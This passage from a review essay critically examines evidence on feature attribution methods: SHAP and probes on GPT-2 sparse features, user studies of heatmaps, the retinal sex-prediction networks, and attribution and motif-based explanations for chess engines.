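| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

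The attribution scores were modestly related to the size of the effect but had no detectable relationship with its direction. On the neural network probe, the attribution methods agreed with each other much more closely (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so their agreement was again poor evidence that they were correct.

The failure on direction is less damaging to SHAP than it looks. For the linear probe, the averaged score of feature j is

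$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where wⱼ is the probe's weight, x̄ⱼ is the feature's average over the 2,000 sentences, and μⱼ is its average over 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the two averages should differ only by chance. The sign of the difference is then close to a coin toss, and multiplying by it scrambles the sign of the weight. The weights alone predicted direction fairly well, with a correlation of 0.41. Averaging signed SHAP scores over a whole dataset was therefore a poor way to find a feature's direction, whatever the quality of the individual scores.

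Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, and they did somewhat better. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features that were active in a sentence and compared the effects with that sentence's own SHAP scores. The average correlation for direction was 0.14 with the linear probe and 0.09 with the neural network, which is too weak to be much use for predicting what a particular feature will do.

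Another problem is that the SHAP scores describe the probe, while the experiment measured effects on GPT-2's own choice of words. Even a perfect account of the probe could fail to predict those effects, because a feature can carry information about a review's sentiment that GPT-2 doesn't use when it chooses the next word.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that in two versions of the language model Gemma 2, some features mainly detect patterns in the input, others mainly drive the output, and few do both. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school" over and over. Another had no such link to the words that activated it, but amplifying it made the model write sensibly about hair. A probe tends to select features of the first kind. Selecting features by direct querying, which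 here meant running the model once with each feature amplified, improved steering two- to threefold.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test with a known answer. They either deleted the only emotional word from a sentence or added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one, and recorded which features changed. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time for added words and 52% of the time for deleted words, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence, as LIME did with the missing watermark. But the added clause always came at the end of the sentence, next to the position where they read the features, while a deleted word could be anywhere. Adding and deleting words at the same position would test whether position explains the difference.

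## Whether accurate attributions help people who have no intuition

Even when attribution scores contain enough information to predict a model, a person still has to extract it. Forward simulation tests whether people can. They see an input and its explanation, predict the model's output, and get a point for matching the model, whether or not the model was right. (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered input.)

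### What an outsider can learn

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, imagine an alien who knows no human language and watches a model sort texts by topic. A heatmap that highlights "basketball" can show the alien that the model connects this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether basketball is a sport or whether the model has made a mistake. The researchers prove that this holds for any explanation computed from the model alone, assuming the explanation contains nothing that could have improved the prediction. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that people can check AI advice only if they know enough about the task to recognise a good answer.

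Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people guessed whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars. They saw the person's age and education, an AI's prediction, and which feature had mattered more to it. For 106 of them, the features were called only "A" and "B". This group agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names. The size of the gap depends on the design, because half the predictions contradicted the common belief that educated people earn more, so anyone who stuck to that belief would have agreed with the AI exactly half the time. Still, the result suggests that people with nothing to check a prediction against tend to accept it.

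Forward simulation is a fair test for people with no intuition for the correct answer because they only have to predict the model's output. Most earlier user studies tested people who were much better informed.

### Getting the answer without the map

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to judge whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap. One group's heatmaps came from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. On everyday photographs, some of them altered to fool the classifier, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the Grad-CAM group and 72.4% for people with no explanation. On photographs of dog breeds, which most people know less well, none of the heatmap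 groups did better than people who saw only the confidence score with the photograph and label.

Nguyen and colleagues also scored the heatmaps by the pointing game and box overlap. The correlation between these scores and people's accuracy never exceeded 0.22, and people were often right when the map missed the object. They could recognise a parrot for themselves, so a poor map did little harm. The question was also about the parrot and not about the classifier. (These metrics measure agreement with an annotator, so the weak correlations say little about faithfulness.)

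Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested 1,150 people with forward simulation. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps. The researchers chose the animal photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so someone who simply named the right animal would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the sessions.

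| Task | No map | Map that ignores the model | Grad-CAM | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6 | 58.6 | 82.5 | 65.6 |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2 | 76.7 | 82.6 | 84.8 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 59.9 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 60.0 |

The leaf task is the closest of these to the retina problem. The participants weren't botanists, and the researchers had picked two families that people can't tell apart by shape. Maps from the plain gradient helped them, which is good evidence that attributions can help people without expertise. But participants did fairly well without maps, so some of the pattern must have been visible without them.

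None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the model's evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the model could be responding to their shape, size or colour. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

They also found that deletion scores were a poor guide to how much a method helped people, and if anything, methods with better scores helped less. This is only weak evidence that faithfulness is unimportant, because deletion is an unreliable measure of it and the methods' maps also look very different. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), a study of 166 people, has the same problem. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven metrics, but people who saw Grad-CAM's maps were better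 at estimating the classifier's accuracy. Their average error was 18 percentage points, compared with 20 for guided backpropagation and 21 for LIME. Grad-CAM's advantage may simply be that its broad patches are easier to read than guided backpropagation's fine outlines.

A control group can show how well people do for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which would be more accurate in the real world. Some people saw random scores as a placebo. On one version of the data, the placebo group was right 60.2% of the time, perhaps because people picked whichever model displayed the smaller error, which would have been right in six examples out of ten. The SHAP group scored 69.5%, almost 20 points better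 than guessing but only about 9 better than the placebo group. On the other version, the SHAP group beat the placebo group by 3 points.

### Heatmaps with a known amount of error

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a task that nobody could do by recognition, using attribution maps that differed only in accuracy.

1. They generated randomly wandering lines of 200 points. To each line they added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points wide, at a random position. The lines had natural peaks and valleys of similar size, so the planted one didn't stand out.
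2. They drew a slightly noisy heatmap over the planted stretch. For three of the four groups, they shifted it left or right at random so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55% of that stretch.
3. Each of 200 participants predicted the "AI's" class for 20 lines with feedback and then for 20 more without it. The heatmaps stayed visible throughout.

There was no real AI, only the rule about peaks and valleys. Guessing would give an accuracy of .50 on the final 20 lines.

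| Overlap with the true region | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The estimated drop was .066, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of .148 to a gain of .017. Baer and colleagues could neither establish that accuracy had fallen nor rule out a drop of .10 (two extra mistakes in 20), the size they had decided to treat as meaningful. If two attribution methods differ by 15 percentage points of overlap, nobody knows whether users would benefit from the better one.

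They ruled out a drop of .10 between 70% and 55%, and suggest that accuracy matters only down to some threshold. A simpler explanation is that people at 70% were already almost guessing. From .544, a drop of .10 would have taken them below chance. The two earlier steps, from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70%, produced similar drops (.066 and .081), so a steady decline that ends at chance fits the data too.

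A map covering 70% of the right region was nearly useless. One likely reason is that a shifted map shows mostly one side of the peak or valley. A peak looks like a falling line if the map is too far right, and so does a valley if the map is too far left. The shifts were random, so a participant who looked for rising or falling lines would learn nothing about the class.

### Right predictions and wrong rules

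The average of .690 with fully accurate maps is misleading because few people scored near it. Participants split into a group that predicted the AI well and a group near chance. Of the 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, which a person who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of doing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate maps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

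Even a perfect map only marked the important stretch of the line, and people still had to notice that the line peaked there for one class and dipped for the other. Only 14 of the 51 could say afterwards that the AI used peaks or valleys. Among the 23 accurate predictors, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one, such as the overall trend, and 2 named none. Some of the nine may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, not the line beneath it.

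People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with fully accurate maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although almost nobody in that group could predict the AI. *How explainable AI affects human performance* likewise warns against inferring usefulness from people's ratings.

Ratings of the explanations correlated with participants' prediction accuracy only when the maps were fully accurate, and then only weakly to moderately (.28 to .43). At 55% overlap, a correlation near zero is unsurprising, because luck alone would account for about four fifths of the variation in scores. The 85% group is more informative because some of its members predicted well and others didn't, but most of the ratings had almost no relationship with accuracy.

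### How far the result extends

The experiment isolates the effect of accuracy better than the image studies did, but its setup was artificial. The rule was simple and involved a single region, whereas a real network may combine many. Real attribution methods also make errors other than shifting a patch sideways. The simulated AI was always right, so nobody had to distinguish what the AI did from what was true.

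Participants were members of the public with university degrees, and half of them finished in about 12 minutes. Ophthalmologists or chess players with longer training might learn more. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so scores near chance at 55% overlap could mean either that the maps gave people no usable information or that they drew attention away from the right place.

### When a correct map doesn't help

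An attribution can accurately describe a model without conveying anything to the person who sees it. In the group with fully accurate maps, which marked the right region by design, 28 of the 51 people still made fewer than 16 correct predictions. Someone who saw the same scores in a study of a real network might have wrongly blamed the attribution method.

When a map doesn't help people in a user study, that counts against the map only if researchers have some reason to think a correct map would have helped. Baer and colleagues had such a reason, because they could compare people who saw accurate maps with people who saw shifted ones. Nobody can make that comparison for the retina network. If the network used a faint tint, a correct heatmap would highlight everything about equally, and a doctor who studied hundreds of such heatmaps might still be unable to predict the network's answer.

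People can also succeed with an inaccurate map. If the experiment had shifted every heatmap 20 points to the right, participants could have learned to look slightly to the left, and might have predicted as well as people with correct maps. Shifting the maps in random directions prevented this. A map could also give away the answer, for example by appearing in red for women and blue for men. Anyone could then predict the network's output perfectly without learning which part of the eye it used. Colin and colleagues prevented this by hiding the heatmaps during their tests. In the experiment with wandering lines, the heatmaps stayed visible, but their position was unrelated to the class.

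A dry run with planted signals could test the doctors as well as the attribution method. If the doctors fail even with heatmaps known to be correct, their failure on the real network is almost no evidence against its heatmaps. If they pass, a later failure is stronger evidence, though not conclusive.

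## Attributions for tasks that models do better than experts

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) describe a real case in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*. They trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict facts such as age, blood pressure and sex. For sex, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97, which means the network would give a randomly chosen man's photograph a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

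Later networks performed almost as well. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.93, or 0.95 with data from both of a patient's eyes combined. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) also reports 0.93, and notes that retina specialists cannot readily do the task.

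### The regions that the maps highlighted

In a retinal photograph, the optic disc is the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the large blood vessels fan out from it in arcs called arcades. The macula is the central area of the retina, and the fovea is the small pit at its center that gives the sharpest vision. The table compares the regions that three groups' maps highlighted for predicting sex, along with those in Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*.

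| Study | Kind of map | Regions highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | attention, 100 photographs | optic disc in 78%, vessels in 71%, no specific feature in 50% |
| Dieck and colleagues | occlusion, 120 photographs | optic disc in 80%, centre of the macula in about 50% |
| Korot and colleagues | scores for whole regions | optic disc and vessel arcades |
| Delavari and colleagues | Guided Grad-CAM | optic disc, vessels and sometimes the fovea |

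The maps highlight the optic disc across the studies, but the disc and the vessels are the sharpest features in the image, so the maps might have highlighted them even if the network didn't rely on them. Guided Grad-CAM, the method in the last row, failed the randomisation tests and would probably highlight the disc and the vessels whatever the network had learned.

Two of the maps also come from different networks than the ones that achieved the high scores. Poplin and colleagues made theirs with smaller, less powerful networks that they trained only to produce heatmaps. Korot and colleagues used a version of their network optimised for small devices.

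Dieck and colleagues have the best evidence that the network relies on the optic disc. They covered parts of each photograph with a grey square and recorded how much the network's output changed. As in other removal tests, the output may have changed partly because the altered photographs look unlike any real eye, and not only because the square hid the disc.

Korot and colleagues concluded that the fovea matters, although their own maps didn't emphasise it. On photographs from an eye hospital, their network was right about 85.4% of the patients without disease at the fovea and 69.4% of those with it. Disease is a more natural way to remove information than a grey square, but it also produces images unlike the training data, which came from mostly healthy volunteers. Patients with a damaged fovea may also have had damage elsewhere.

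The network was still right on 77.0% of 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, often because the landmarks weren't clearly visible, compared with 86.5% of good photographs. So it may rely partly on something coarse, such as differences in brightness, that remains in a bad photograph. Readers couldn't tell this from a heatmap that highlights the optic disc.

### Using a heatmap as a source of hypotheses

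Even an attribution map that correctly highlighted the optic disc wouldn't show which feature of the disc the network responds to. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses maps to suggest hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes differ, then tests those hypotheses with measurements on new photographs.

1. **Train a network.** They trained VGG16 to predict sex, using 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes for training and testing. Its AUC was 0.66 on one collection and 0.73 on another, far below 0.97, because they had about 540 times fewer training images than Poplin and colleagues.
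2. **Look for ideas.** They examined the heatmaps, and also altered photographs step by step to make the network more confident that an eye was male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. This led to 14 hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches.
3. **Make a shortlist.** They measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs and kept nine that differed between the sexes. (Their results list ten with p-values below 0.05. They didn't retest the tenth, the area that vessels cover in the macula.)
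4. **Test the shortlist.** They measured the nine features again in 400 further photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests. Five differences held up.

The table gives the size of each difference, measured as the gap between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Feature | 100 photographs | 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.073 | 0.272 | yes |
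| Number of branching points and ends (nodes) | 0.981 | 0.299 | yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.787 | 0.206 | yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.712 | 0.119 | no |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.606 | 0.194 | yes |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.590 | 0.007 | no |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.554 | 0.021 | no |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.513 | 0.049 | no |
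| Brightness of the ring around the disc | 0.349 | 0.243 | yes |

Every difference shrank, most by more than two thirds. Such shrinkage is expected after picking the largest of many differences in a small sample, because some look large partly by chance. Anyone who had stopped after the first 100 photographs would have reported that men's and women's vessels differ greatly.

Two of the confirmed results, total vessel length and upper vessel coverage, only just passed, with adjusted p-values of 0.045 and 0.048. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), a preprint of the study by Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, reports that the 400 photographs came from 297 patients. The statistical test treated two eyes from the same person as independent, and correcting for this could raise both p-values above the usual limit of 0.05.

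The same group later applied the first two steps to people with diabetic eye disease. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), the maps highlighted the macula in women's eyes, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men's. The paper suggests that diabetes may damage women's and men's eyes differently, but presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. One reason to doubt it is that an earlier study of sex prediction, which wasn't about diabetes, found a similar pattern. That study, described in the group's 2023 paper, used a network designed to be easier to interpret, and found that the macula supplied most of the evidence for women and the optic disc most of the evidence for men.

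### A real difference that the network may not use

The 2023 preprint says the five confirmed differences "represent those that are used by the CNN model", on the grounds that they came only from the network. This doesn't follow, because the final test compared measurements of 400 eyes with the patients' sex and did not involve the network. The results would have been the same if the researchers had chosen the same hypotheses at random.

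It is also unsurprising that some of the hypotheses were right. Someone looking for sex differences in the retina without a heatmap would probably start with the optic disc and the vessels, because they are the easiest to measure. Takehiro Yamashita's group started there, guided by clinical knowledge, and also found differences.

The study could have tested three separate claims, and each needs its own experiment.

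| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Men's retinal vessels have more branches | Count the branches in new photographs of men and women |
| The network uses the number of branches | Add or erase branches in a photograph and run the network again |
| The heatmap was right to highlight the vessels | Compare its scores with the effects of such edits |

Delavari and colleagues carried out only the first. An easier check on the second would be to run the network on the 400 photographs and see whether, among the men, eyes with more branches get higher "male" scores. If they don't, the network probably isn't counting branches. Even if they do, it could be using something correlated with branching, such as vessel thickness.

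Dieck and colleagues tested one of their hypotheses on the network itself. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off, which might leave a patchwork in the retina that the network could detect. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they can't have the patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should have labelled many of these women as men, but it labelled 33 of 36 as female. This is good evidence that the network uses something else, and the test didn't require anyone to know what a patchwork would look like.

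Their other ideas from the maps also did badly. The maps highlighted the disc and the macula, so they drew boxes around the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs and compared the boxes' sizes, positions and distances apart. The measurements for men and women largely overlapped. After inspecting hundreds of photographs, they noticed that the angles between the main vessels differed between men and women. They credit the occlusion maps with drawing their attention to that area.

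### Teaching people to see the difference

Delavari and colleagues also tried to teach their findings to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw one man's eye and one woman's and had to pick the man's. Both groups performed at chance before training. The training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation on the confirmed differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback.

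| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

The ophthalmologists did no better than the other participants, despite their years of looking at retinas. The participants' scores can be compared directly with the networks' AUCs, because an AUC is the share of pairs, with one image from each class, that a network ranks correctly. The participants did about as well as the network that inspired the training (0.66 to 0.73) and far worse than the network of Poplin and colleagues (0.97).

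It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the five differences. Someone who always chose the eye with more nodes would be right about 58% of the time, assuming the number of nodes follows a normal distribution in each sex. Someone who measured all five features exactly and combined them perfectly would be right about 65% of the time if the features were independent. The real limit is probably lower because the features are related: an eye with more branches also has more nodes. The participants scored 66%. They may have picked up other cues during the 50 practice pairs, or the test photographs may have shown the differences unusually clearly. A third group that practised without seeing the presentation would have helped separate these explanations.

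An online quiz by Dieck and colleagues provides a rough substitute. Its 210 participants learned about the angles between vessels and practiced on 50 photographs with feedback. They then averaged 54% on single photographs, which corresponds to about 56% on pairs. So practice with feedback isn't enough to reach 66%, which is some evidence that the presentation by Delavari and colleagues helped. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different people and photographs.

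Neither result provides much evidence about the heatmaps, because people can learn a real difference between men's and women's eyes whether or not any network uses it.

### How much of the network's success is still unexplained

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, use a much longer list of features. They took 42 measurements of each of 1,653 healthy eyes, including vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the retina at nine places. A simple statistical model predicted sex from these measurements with 80.4% accuracy. In their studies, women tended to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener retina around the disc.

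They contrast this with an accuracy of 97% for AI, but Poplin's 0.97 is an AUC, not an accuracy. If the network's scores for men and for women follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.97 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%. (The formula gives 85% for the network of Korot and colleagues, close to the 86.5% they measured.) The measurements therefore leave roughly twice as many errors as the best network, though the two studies used different populations.

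Even a list of measurements that matched the network's 91% accuracy wouldn't prove that the network uses them, so more is probably unknown than the gap in accuracy suggests. Preprocessing can also change what a network can use. Dieck and colleagues think they didn't find the colour difference that Yamashita's group found because their adjustments to the photographs evened out the colours. As of 2026, Yamashita and colleagues still describe the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

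### Which chess pieces explain a move

Attributions are easier to check in chess than in retinal images, because a strong engine can evaluate almost any position that a researcher sets up. The researcher can test whether a knight matters by removing it and running the engine again.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) uses this idea in SARFA, an attribution method that explains why an engine chose a particular move â in position s. An engine gives each legal move a value Q, and removing a piece may change all of these values. Earlier methods measured the drop in the chosen move's value, or the change in the position's overall value or in the engine's preferences among moves. By these measures, the queen nearly always looks important, because losing it makes every move worse.

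SARFA first turns the values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much the chosen move's share falls when the piece is gone:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Here s′ is the position without the piece. It then calculates how much the other moves' values have shifted relative to one another, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, D. The final score combines the two:

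$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

A piece gets a high score if removing it lowers the value of the chosen move but doesn't change the relative values of the other moves. For example, suppose the engine values its best move at 5 and each of 30 other moves at 0.

| Effect of removing the piece | Drop in the best move's value | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|
| Knight: the best move falls to 0 | 5 | 0.89 |
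| Queen: every move falls by 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Pawn: one other move rises to 5 | 0 | 0.33 |

SARFA distinguishes the knight from the queen, which the simple drop can't do. The pawn is harder to judge. Puri and colleagues consider such a pawn irrelevant, and their penalty lowers its score but not to zero. Yet the pawn is the only reason no other move is as good as the best one. The pawn is irrelevant to why the best move is good but relevant to why the engine ranked that move above the alternative, so the correct score again depends on which of these the score is meant to explain.

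### Puzzles and an answer key from experts

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 40 experienced club players, who tried to solve 15 chess puzzles with or without a map of the important pieces. They compared SARFA with two other methods, one from Greydanus and colleagues and one from Iyer and colleagues.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67 seconds |
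| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102 seconds |

(The paper's text says that the maps by Iyer and colleagues were slightly better than no map, but its own figures show that they were much worse.)

SARFA's maps clearly helped players, partly because the engine's move was also the puzzle's solution, so a map that highlighted the right pieces revealed part of the answer. Unlike in forward simulation, players didn't have to predict the moves of an engine that might be wrong. The study shows that SARFA picks out pieces that help a person find the winning idea, but the engine may have found the same move by other means. The low scores with the rival maps show that a misleading map can be worse than none, since these players could solve more than half of the puzzles unaided and did much worse when a map highlighted the wrong pieces.

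Puri and colleagues also made an answer key for 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA's scores matched the key better than the other methods' scores did.

This tests plausibility, as the pointing game does, but it is a better test. A puzzle's solution is usually a short forced sequence, and an expert who has solved it knows which pieces it needs. If the knight protects the bishop and the move fails without that protection, the knight matters to any human or machine that plays the move for that reason.

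The key stops working when experts don't understand the move. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that its developers estimated a human would play one time in 10,000. If three Go experts had marked the important stones before anyone had explained the move, they could only have marked those that mattered to plans they knew. A map that reproduced those plans would have scored well, while one that revealed AlphaGo's actual reason would have lost points for every stone it highlighted that the experts hadn't marked. The majority vote makes this worse, because two experts who missed the new idea would outvote one who saw it.

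Experts may understand such a move later. Chess masters have learned from AlphaZero, a neural network engine, that pushing the rook's pawn far up the board can restrict a castled king. An expert could now mark that pawn as important in an answer key for evaluating attribution maps. But experts can only do this after people have found the idea in some other way, and they wanted the map to help them find it.

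### Piece-level Shapley values

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) explains a chess engine's evaluation of a position instead of its choice of move. The features are all the pieces except the kings. The method removes many different sets of pieces, converts the engine's evaluation of each resulting position into a probability that White wins, and calculates Shapley values from these probabilities.

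The baseline is unusually well justified. With only the two kings left, the game is a draw, so the starting value is exactly 0.5.

The positions in between are harder to evaluate. With 30 pieces, there are about a billion possible sets of pieces, so the software samples at most 10,000 positions and gives the engine a tenth of a second for each. Some are illegal, for instance because the side to move is already giving checkmate. The software then lets the other side move, and if the position is still illegal, it records a draw. Whose turn it is can decide a game, so this repair can change the value for reasons unrelated to the missing piece.

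The conversion to probabilities also affects the scores. By Spinnato's formula, losing a rook's worth of advantage (five pawns) lowers White's chances by 36 percentage points if White was five pawns ahead, but by only 11 points if White was ten pawns ahead. A rook can therefore get a small score because the game is already won, even if it is White's only active piece.

In one of Spinnato's examples, a white pawn counts in Black's favour because, in several of the altered positions, White could checkmate Black if the pawn were gone. This may surprise a player and reveal a real pattern. But the altered positions are missing other pieces too, and those checkmates may be impossible in the actual game. Spinnato warns that a piece's score does not measure the effect of removing it from the current position.

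The evidence consists of examples that agree with chess teaching. The bishop scores higher than the knight in an open endgame, and lower where pawns block it. These results are reassuring, but they come from positions that players already understand. A surprising score could be a discovery or a side effect of the illegal boards.

### Testing whether an idea works in new positions

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) score explanations of chess moves without asking anyone whether they sound right. The explanations are ideas in words, such as "the opponent's pieces are tied to defending", instead of scores for pieces. A language model must write each idea as a short program, called a motif, that returns true or false for any position.

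1. Take a position in which the engine Stockfish prefers one move to another by at least three quarters of a pawn.
2. Let Stockfish play on after each move, and collect positions in which the advantage survived and positions that followed the weaker move.
3. Show the language model four positions of each kind and ask for motifs that are true only where the advantage survived.
4. Test each motif on 24 new positions. Eight retain the advantage and eight follow the weaker move. The other eight begin with the better move, but a later mistake throws the advantage away.
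5. Score the motif by its accuracy on whichever of these three groups it handles worst.

The positions with a later mistake expose motifs that fit by accident. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the examples, but the pawn was still there after the advantage had gone. When Press and Golubev asked Anthropic's model Fable 5 for motifs directly, most fit by accident and the average score was 0.031. Their method, BinProp, first builds a collection of motifs that are more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, then picks the ones that fit the position. This raised Fable 5's score to 0.296, the highest of eight language models.

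That is a large improvement, but from a low starting point. Tossing a coin for each position would score about 0.35 on average, because it would be right half the time overall but less often in its worst group. Motifs can score lower than this because they tend to have the same truth value across many similar positions, and a motif that is always true scores zero. An average of 0.296 therefore doesn't show that a typical motif explains its move.

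A second experiment gives better evidence. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators, each from a set of ten motifs, and checked how often each one agreed with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.66, so the score must reflect some real knowledge of chess.

They also asked 15 titled players to choose between explanations. The players preferred the higher-scoring one 60.8% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49.8 to 71.5%, so this could be chance. The preference was stronger on questions where most players agreed. Where they disagree, the engine's evaluations are the more useful standard, since the purpose is to explain moves that people find hard to understand.

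Press and Golubev state that their score measures whether an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine uses that idea. The retinal study has the same limitation to a greater degree, because Delavari and colleagues checked their hypotheses against the patients' sex, which the network sometimes gets wrong. Press and Golubev check motifs against Stockfish's own evaluations, so a successful motif predicts the engine's behaviour in new positions, even if the engine calculates its answer differently.

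Researchers can get closer to a chess engine's reasoning by starting from its internal activity. Press and Golubev describe how Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's activations along strong and weak lines of play, kept the patterns that another program could learn, and tested whether four grandmasters could learn them from example positions.

A heatmap could be tested in the same way once somebody has turned it into a prediction. If somebody infers from a heatmap that a white pawn on f4 is blocking White's own attack, White's evaluation should usually rise in continuations where that pawn moves or disappears and little else changes. Stockfish can check this in minutes. The equivalent test for retinal photographs is to darken the ring around the optic disc in a few hundred of them and see whether the network's "male" scores go up.
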